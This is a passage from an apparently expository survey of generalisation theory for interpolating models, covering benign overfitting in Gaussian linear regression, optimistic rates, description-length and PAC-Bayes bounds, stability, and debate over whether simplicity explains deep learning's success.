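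An interpolator whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. If its norm exceeds the minimum only by a fixed amount, its risk still converges to σ². These results are useful because training rarely finds the exact minimum-norm solution.

Neither a short weight vector nor an exact fit is enough on its own for low risk. Some problems have no good interpolator. With n examples and p Gaussian features, even an interpolator chosen with full knowledge of the distribution has an expected risk of σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). For 1,000 examples, that is about 2σ² with 2,000 features and 1.11σ² with 10,000. So no interpolator is consistent when p grows only in proportion to n, although methods that leave some noise unfitted can be.

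### The main inequality for Gaussian features

Koehler and colleagues extended the idea to Gaussian features with any covariance matrix. As before, θ is the true weight vector, k is the number of strong directions, T is the sum of the weak eigenvalues, and r_k and R_k are the two effective ranks of the tail. For any B of at least ‖θ‖, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector w of length at most B that fits the sample exactly satisfies

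R(w) ≤ (1 + η)·B²T/n,

where η is of order √(k/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/r_k).

Leaving aside the strong directions and the small error terms, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let v be the difference w − θ, with each component multiplied by the standard deviation of the inputs in that direction. The risk is then ‖v‖² + σ², and w fits the sample exactly if Zv = ξ, where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and ξ is the vector of label noise.
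2. Gordon's comparison theorem for Gaussian processes allows one to replace the matrix Z by two Gaussian vectors, g with n entries and h with one entry per feature. The condition for an exact fit becomes: the length of ‖v‖g − ξ is at most ⟨h, v⟩.
3. The vectors g and ξ are almost perpendicular, so the squared length on the left is about n‖v‖² + nσ², which is n times the risk.
4. The right-hand side is at most about B√T, because rescaling h by the standard deviations of the features gives a vector of length about √T. Squaring both sides gives nR(w) ≤ B²T.

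To apply the inequality to the minimum-norm interpolator, one also needs its length. Koehler and colleagues prove that

‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ + σ√(n/T),

up to a factor close to 1 on the second term if n/R_k is small. The first term pays for the signal and the second for the noise. Using this length as B gives

R(ŵ) ≤ (σ + ‖θ‖√(T/n))²,

again up to factors close to 1. The factor n/T from fitting the noise cancels the factor T/n in the main inequality, which leaves σ². The risk therefore converges to the Bayes risk if k/n, ‖θ‖√(T/n) and n/R_k all go to zero. These conditions include the ones that Bartlett, Long and colleagues found by analysing the interpolator directly. They are slightly more general, because the total variance of the strong directions no longer matters.

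The rates are less precise. In the worked example, with 50 strong directions and ‖θ‖ = σ = 1, the squared length of the interpolator is about 96, so B²T/n is 0.96. This is below the Bayes risk of 1, so the correction η is not negligible. The theorem requires η to be at most 1, and the proof allows a constant of up to 66 in η. With a constant of 66, the theorem applies to 50 strong directions only if there are more than 200,000 examples.

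The theorem assumes a linear true function, jointly Gaussian features, and Gaussian noise independent of the features. The noise could also be sub-Gaussian, but the proof depends on the features being exactly Gaussian.

The same approach works for other norms. Koehler and colleagues used it to give what they believe is the first proof that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can be consistent when the labels are noisy. The proof requires the logarithm of the number of weak features to grow faster than the sample size.

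### Models that do not fit exactly

Training often stops before the error reaches zero. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, therefore extended the inequality to models with any training error. For Gaussian linear regression, all models in a class with Rademacher complexity C satisfy

R(w) ≤ (√Rₙ(w) + C)²,

up to small error terms. For weight vectors of length at most B, C is about B√(T/n) if one again treats the strong directions separately. With zero training error, this gives back B²T/n.

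An "optimistic rate" is a bound that improves when the training error is low. Earlier versions had an extra factor of 200,000·log³n. The factor hardly matters in classical problems, where C² goes to zero as the sample grows. But for a model that interpolates noise, C² is about σ², so even an extra factor of 2 would double the bound. *Optimistic Rates* reduces the factor to exactly 1.

Ridge regression shows how the two terms trade off. In the worked example, the weak features already act like a penalty of T = 10. Adding an explicit penalty λ to the sum of squared errors leaves a share λ/(λ + T) of each noise term unfitted. For σ = 1, and counting only the noise, a short calculation gives:

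| Explicit penalty λ | Training error | √Rₙ(w) | Complexity C | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

As the model fits more noise, its training error falls, but its weights grow just enough to keep the bound the same. *Optimistic Rates* proves that when the conditions for benign interpolation hold, the risk itself is nearly constant along this path, from the point where the weight vector is as long as θ to an exact fit. In a simulation with 600 examples, the bound stayed close to the true risk for all penalties. Without the condition on n/R_k, the choice of penalty matters, but a well-chosen one can still make the risk converge to σ².

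The same theory also gives exact answers when fitting noise is costly. Ordinary least squares with half as many features as examples has a training error of σ²/2. Here the complexity term depends on the excess risk itself, and the inequality becomes

√R ≤ √(σ²/2) + √((R − σ²)/2).

The only solution is R = 2σ², which matches the formula by Hastie and colleagues. With a different complexity term, the theory also reproduces their formula for minimum-norm interpolation with more features than examples, so it covers both sides of the double-descent peak. However, the error terms in its guarantee shrink like n^(−1/4), which is slower than the actual convergence of the least-squares risk.

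Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, allow other losses. They smooth the loss f by replacing its value at a prediction a with the smallest value of f(u, y) + t(u − a)² over all u. The risk under the smoothed loss is then at most the ordinary training error plus tC², apart from small error terms. For squared loss, smoothing only multiplies the loss by t/(1 + t), so

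R(w) ≤ (1 + 1/t)·Rₙ(w) + (1 + t)·C².

Choosing the best t gives (√Rₙ(w) + C)² again. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩)², has the same property, which leads to a consistency result for maximum-margin classifiers. The labels may depend in any way on a few linear combinations of the features, but the features must still be Gaussian.

### Beyond Gaussian features

Koehler and colleagues expected their inequality to hold for many other feature distributions. But the Gaussian assumption makes an input's strong and weak components independent, which excludes harmful cases such as Shamir's counterexample, where the length of the weak component depended on the strong one.

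Independence of the features is not always enough for benign interpolation either. In Barzilai and Shamir's counterexample for the sum of absolute weights, the weak features were independent and equal to +s or −s. If the features are instead Gaussian, with the same variances and the same exponentially large number of dimensions, the theory of Koehler and colleagues shows that interpolation is benign. The covariance matrix therefore does not determine the outcome.

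This counterexample does not necessarily contradict the inequality R(w) ≤ C² for interpolators. When every pattern of signs across the examples occurs in some feature, fitting the noise requires weights whose absolute values add up to about max|ξᵢ|/s. The Rademacher complexity of models with weights up to this total is about max|ξᵢ|, so the bound is about max ξᵢ², which is well above σ² and can grow with n. The estimate of how large the weights must be, which for Gaussian features depends on the average squared noise, fails here.

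For ℓp norms with p above 1, Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian comparison theorem with an argument based on the dual problem. They fix the weights on the strong features and consider the smallest-norm weights on the weak features that fit the remaining errors. With many independent sub-Gaussian weak features, a central limit argument shows that this smallest norm is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the error vector, as it would be for Gaussian features. Minimising the norm is then close to least squares on the strong features. The argument requires that no single example dominates. The theorem covers only minimum-norm interpolators, so it has no counterpart to the limit of 1.21σ² for an interpolator whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum.

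Two other papers from 2026 use the geometry of high-dimensional convex sets. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) extends earlier results on ℓp norms from Gaussian to sub-Gaussian features. Its method suits norms whose unit ball is round, without flat faces, which excludes the sum of absolute weights. A second paper with the same main title (Kur and Pathak, 2026) recovers the known excess risk of about σ²/ln(p/n) for that norm without the comparison theorem, but still assumes independent standard Gaussian features.

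There is much less evidence for neural networks. Koehler and colleagues describe work by Yang, Bai and Mei on a model with random nonlinear features, in which uniform convergence over interpolators gives a nonvacuous bound. That work considers only models whose weight vectors are at most α times the minimum length, for a fixed α > 1, so one would expect a bound near α²σ² rather than σ². Koehler and colleagues leave open whether the approach can be extended to deep networks, where it is also unclear which norm should replace the length of the weight vector.

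## Bounds for the model actually learned, and the appeal to simplicity

The classical bound for a finite class allows the same gap between risk and training error for every function in it. A description-length bound allows a different gap for each function, small for a few and large for most. The class can then be arbitrarily large, because the guarantee for the learned model depends only on the gap allowed for that model.

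### A bound from description length

Before seeing any data, give each function h in a countable class a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a position paper by Andrew Gordon Wilson, has three steps:

1. For a fixed h and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that R(h) exceeds Rₙ(h) by t or more by exp(−2nt²).
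2. Choose t separately for each function, so that exp(−2nt²) = P(h)·δ. This gives t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).
3. Add up the probabilities P(h)·δ over all functions. The sum is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + t(h), including the one that training picks.

Equal weights of 1/|F| give the usual bound for a finite class. Unequal weights can come from a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If h has a codeword of K bits, set P(h) = 2^(−K). For the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and for every such code they add up to at most 1. The bound becomes

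R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a model of 5,000 bits, the penalty is about 0.19. The formula does not include the number of parameters, but an uncompressed network takes far too many bits to give a useful bound. The weights of Zhang and colleagues' Inception network take up about 53 million bits, which gives a penalty of 19. For this sample size, the penalty falls below 1 only if the model fits into about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

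In practice, K is the size of the compressed file plus a few bits that mark where the file ends. One has to choose the code before seeing the data, because otherwise one could give the codeword 0 to whatever model training returned, and its description would always be one bit long.

### The cost of memorised noise

Suppose a 5,000-bit rule predicts the correct label for every input, and noise flips 10 per cent of the binary labels in both the training sample and new data. The rule's risk is then 0.10, the Bayes risk. A second model follows the same rule except at the training inputs with flipped labels, where it outputs the flipped label. It fits the sample exactly, and its risk is also 0.10 if new inputs never coincide with training inputs.

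The second model needs a much longer description. There are about 2^23,440 ways to choose 5,000 flipped labels out of 50,000, but fewer than 2^23,000 descriptions shorter than 23,000 bits. Almost every pattern of flips therefore takes at least 23,000 bits to record, and those bits alone give a penalty of 0.40.

For a model without training errors, the argument for finite classes gives a sharper bound. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = P(h)·δ yields

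R(h) ≤ 1 − exp(−(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n).

Even so, the exact fit gets the worse guarantee:

| Model | Bits | Training error | Bound on the risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Rule plus memorised flips | 28,440 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With more data, the first bound approaches 0.10, but the second never falls below 0.28 because the number of bits needed to record the noise grows in proportion to the sample size. So even when interpolation is benign, a description-length bound cannot show that it is.

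### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single model by a probability distribution Q over models. Q may depend on the data in any way, but one still has to fix the weights P, now called the prior, in advance. The average risk of models drawn from Q then exceeds their average training error by at most about

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)).

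The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the resulting bound is almost the same as the description-length bound.

Spreading Q over many models helps when most weights hardly affect the predictions. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that can take any typical value without harming the predictions keeps this distribution and adds nothing to the divergence. A weight that has to stay within about 0.001 of zero adds about 6.4. If only 500 of a network's million weights need this precision, the divergence is about 3,200, and the penalty for 50,000 examples is 0.18. Writing down one particular network from Q would mean recording all million weights.

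PAC-Bayes bounds also include a penalty for fitting noise. No model fits two different labellings of the same inputs, so the prior probability is divided among the 2^23,440 patterns of flips. For a typical pattern, the models that fit it together have prior probability at most about 2^(−23,440). Any Q that puts all its probability on these models has a divergence of at least about 16,200, which again gives a penalty of 0.40.

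### Values for trained networks

Some of these bounds are informative for ordinary data. Wilson recounts that Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on MNIST, but that the corresponding bound for noisy labels was vacuous, as would be expected because noisy labels take more bits to fit. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) showed that, with probability at least 95 per cent, a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images. The zero-error bound above would give this value only if the model fit into about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes.

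Such results usually apply to a compressed version of the network. Wilson replies that the compressed networks often predict nearly as well as the originals, and that more recent bounds for language models with billions of parameters do not require this kind of compression. Some bounds become tighter as models grow, because large trained networks can be easier to compress than small ones.

For language models, the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound for GPT-2 is vacuous unless it is lower than that. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of sparse features active in a model, about 10,000, instead of its number of parameters. For Gemma-2B, the resulting bound is 13.60 bits, equivalent to a uniform choice among about 12,400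 tokens, while the measured loss is 6.43 bits, equivalent to a choice among 86. For GPT-2 Small, reducing the calibration size from 200,000 to 32,000 raised the bound from 14.84 bits to a vacuous 20.11 bits.

The tightest recent bounds are for fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that generate answers and receive a reward when an automatic checker accepts them. Only the change from the pretrained model needs to be described, because the pretrained model is available before fine-tuning starts. The guarantee requires the fine-tuning prompts to be independent of the pretrained model, so it would not hold if pretraining had included them.

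Generated answers are random, which the standard proof does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw the randomness in advance. Adding suitable random numbers to the scores of all possible tokens, and then picking the token with the highest total, gives each token exactly its intended probability. Once the random numbers are fixed, the answer is an ordinary function of the prompt and the model. If an update takes C bits, and the model gives k answers to each of m prompts, its true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy minus

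(1 + 1/√k)·√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

An update of 200 bits, measured with 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, would have a penalty of about 0.10.

To make updates this small, they first train a teacher model without tight limits on its size. They then train a student model to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, which are rounded to a small set of values. The teacher's size does not affect the bound, since only the student has to be described. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

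| Model | Task | Guarantee | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with millions of parameters | CIFAR-10 | Error of at most 16.6% | Guessing: 90% |
| GPT-2 Small | Next token | At most 14.84 bits | Guessing: 15.62; measured: 7.37 |
| Gemma-2B | Next token | At most 13.60 bits | Guessing: 17.97; measured: 6.43 |
| Fine-tuned language models (Zhu and colleagues) | Mathematics, programming, general knowledge, database queries | Accuracy 9–51% above the pretrained model's | Within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy |

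A held-out test set is an easier way to certify accuracy. With 10,000 test examples, the margin is only 0.014. These bounds are still interesting because they derive the trained model's good predictions from its training error and compressed size, and so offer a possible reason for its success.

### Stability, and why interpolators lack it

Another approach looks at the learning algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example never changes its expected loss on any example by more than β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β:

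1. Train a model f on the sample. Then replace the example zᵢ by a fresh one and train a second model, f′.
2. For f′, zᵢ is a new example. The expected loss of f′ on zᵢ is therefore the algorithm's expected risk.
3. The expected loss of f on zᵢ, averaged over i, is the expected training error. By stability, the two losses differ by at most β.

An interpolator has zero loss on zᵢ, so the expected change in loss at zᵢ equals the expected risk. β is therefore at least the expected risk, which is at least the Bayes risk. On noisy data the Bayes risk is positive, so β cannot go to zero for any interpolator.

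An interpolator can predict the majority label everywhere except at training points with the other label. Replacing one of those exceptional points changes the prediction there from right to wrong, so β = 1 and the stability bound is vacuous. The risk still equals the Bayes risk, because the change affects a single point and risk is an average over inputs, whereas β depends on the worst input.

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, follows this sensitivity through training. Suppose two runs start from the same model and their data differ in one example. If step t multiplies the existing difference between their predictors by at most aₜ and adds at most bₜ, then unrolling the inequality

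Δₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜΔₜ + bₜ

bounds the final difference. With aₜ = 0.9 and bₜ = 0.01 at every step, the difference never exceeds 0.1. With aₜ = 1, the bound grows by 0.01 at each step.

Katende also states a theorem that in some cases of benign linear regression, this bound stays above a positive constant with a probability that does not vanish. The proof only sketches why one example can have such a large effect, but the argument about zᵢ above gives a simple reason.

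The experiments do not test benign interpolation. They use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 features and a noise variance of 0.0625. Gradient descent ends with a training error of about 0.064, far from an exact fit. Raising its step size from 0.05 to 0.40 makes the stability bound eight times as large but leaves the test error at 0.060. Adam comes close to an exact fit, but its stability bound is 28 and its test error is 0.22, so this fit is both unstable and harmful.

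### A bound without probability

Stability analysis compares models trained on slightly different data. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) make a similar comparison for any two datasets, without assuming that either is a random sample. They avoid this assumption because no one can verify, even in principle, that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

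Let f be the minimum-norm interpolator of the old data, and g the minimum-norm interpolator of the old and new data together. If the norm is Euclidean, or comes from a kernel, then

average squared error of f on the new data ≤ D²·(‖g‖² − ‖f‖²).

Here D² measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones. It is the largest average squared value at the new inputs among functions of norm 1 that are zero at every old input. The proof is short:

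1. Both f and g fit the old data, so g − f is zero at every old input.
2. Since g also fits the new data, g − f equals the error of f at each new input. By the definition of D, the average squared error is at most D²‖g − f‖².
3. As in the earlier argument about gradient descent, f is perpendicular to g − f, so ‖g − f‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖f‖².

The single training example from earlier has features (1, 1) and label 2, so the minimum-norm weights are (1, 1). Suppose a new example has features (1, 0) and label 1.4. The model predicts 1, so its squared error is 0.16. Fitting both examples requires the weights (1.4, 0.6), which raises the squared norm from 2 to 2.32. The only directions that leave the old prediction unchanged are multiples of (1, −1), which gives D² = 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which equals the squared error. The bound and the squared error are always equal for a single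 new example in this setting.

Raginsky and Recht trace the inequality to 1959 work on numerical approximation, and they add probability only at the end. Suppose the examples are independent draws, every input has norm at most B, and some function f⋆ fits all possible data exactly. Then the expected squared error on each new example is at most B² times the expected increase in the learned function's squared norm. These increases add up to at most ‖f⋆‖², so for some sample size up to n, the expected squared error is at most B²‖f⋆‖²/n.

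With noisy labels, no such f⋆ exists and the norm keeps growing, but the inequality can still be accurate. In the earlier benign linear regression example, with 1,000 examples, 50 strong directions and a million weak ones, D² for a new input is about 10.5. Fitting one more noisy label adds about 0.1σ² to the squared norm. The product is 1.05σ², close to the sum of the earlier estimates, which were σ² for the noise in the new label and 0.051σ² for the excess risk.

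But the extra norm depends on the new labels, so one cannot compute it when the model is trained. To predict the error in advance, one has to assume something that keeps the extra norm small.

The training data alone are enough to bound the leave-one-out error of a maximum-margin classifier, with no assumption about where the data came from. This error is the share of the n training examples that are misclassified when each is left out in turn and the classifier is trained on the others. It is at most B²‖f‖²/n, where B is the maximum input length and f is the classifier of smallest norm with y·f(x) ≥ 1 on all n examples. If B is 1 and the margin is 0.1, ‖f‖² is 100, and with 50,000 examples the bound is 0.002. The margin bound in the previous section gave 0.09 for the same numbers, but it holds with high probability for a whole class, while the leave-one-out result bounds risk only on average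 over random samples.

Raginsky and Recht note that this method cannot separate PAC-Bayes bounds from probability. For more general models, under conditions on smoothness and curvature, they show only that at least one minimiser on the old data does almost as well on the new data as the model that best fits the new data. Unless the minimiser is unique, training may return a different one.

### Does simplicity explain the success?

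*Fit without fear*, a survey by Mikhail Belkin, proposes the general rule of choosing the smoothest function that fits the data exactly, for some suitable measure of smoothness. Belkin calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Kernel interpolation follows the rule exactly, because it minimises the kernel's norm. In experiments that Belkin describes, interpolation with the Laplace kernel came close to the Bayes risk even with 80 per cent of the labels replaced by random ones.

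The rule also suggests why error can fall again as models grow past the interpolation threshold. Enlarging the class cannot make the smoothest exact fit rougher, just as it cannot increase the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. As Belkin acknowledges, this improves predictions only if the chosen measure of smoothness is right for the problem.

Wilson generalises the idea by combining a very flexible class with a preference for simple functions, without ruling out any others. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each power of x. It fits a simple curve using mainly low powers, but it can also fit pure noise. In another experiment, on three problems with 10 to 100 training examples, a polynomial of degree 15 with an increasing penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

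According to Wilson, the description-length bound formalizes this intuition as a theorem that a model will have low risk if it fits the data well and has a short description. Wilson adds that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions, which would explain why the same architectures work on so many problems.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this changes the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems connect a small generalisation gap to the simplicity of a class, whose functions need not be simple themselves. The newer accounts use the word for a property of a single function, such as a small norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to low risk without an assumption about the learning problem. They think that calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

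The description-length bound seems to be a counterexample, since it applies to individual models and holds for every distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only when the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code, which depends on the data.

An artificial code shows what is right in both positions. Suppose we list 2^5,000 functions with completely random outputs before seeing any data, and use each function's number on the list as its codeword. Every function then has a 5,000-bit description and the same penalty of 0.19 as before, although none is simple in any ordinary sense, because the proof only requires that the list be made in advance. But almost certainly, no function on this list matches more than 70 per cent of 50,000 given binary labels. Whether a short program in an ordinary programming language matches nearly all of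 them depends on the data.

Wilson is right that, once someone has found such a program, the guarantee requires no assumption about the data except independent sampling. The theorem does not explain why such a program exists, and on that point the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues stands.

They also object that the length of a description depends on the language. Wilson replies that a compiler can translate one language into another and usually takes up kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. However, the bound depends on the number of examples, not their size in bytes. The reply fails for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 examples, because a 10-kilobyte compiler would raise the penalty for the 5,000-bit model from 0.19 to 0.77. It works for very large datasets, since with a billion examples the penalty would be only 0.005.

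Noisy labels raise a further difficulty. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" for models that can fit noise but still predict well when trained on structured data. This is weaker than benign interpolation, which also requires the excess risk to go to zero. In the table of the two models with flipped labels, the bound was lower for the rule that did not fit the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that Wilson's theorem may be a form of classical regularisation, which gives up some fit for simplicity. The theorem supports a preference for short descriptions, but not for fitting every label.

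Belkin's rule has a more direct problem. Karhadkar and colleagues proved that when the dimension is fixed and the labels are noisy, even the smoothest exact fits can have excess risk that never goes to zero. Smoothness is therefore not enough in general, though it may be a good guide for particular kinds of data.

### What assumption about the data would help

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify a preference for simple models. The boldest is to assume that the world is simple. They find such a general assumption hard to believe, and circular if the success of machine learning is the only evidence for it. A second is to assume that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. This seems plausible for curated datasets, but less so for text gathered from the internet.

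The third approach is to look for assumptions that hold in particular domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have special statistical regularities, including power laws, which deep networks are well suited to discover. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the preference of standard ReLU networks for simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

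The theorems on benign interpolation in linear regression already have this form, because their conditions on strong and weak directions concern the data. One can check these conditions against the spectrum of the inputs and the location of the signal. No one has yet found comparably precise conditions that explain why deep networks predict well after fitting real data exactly.
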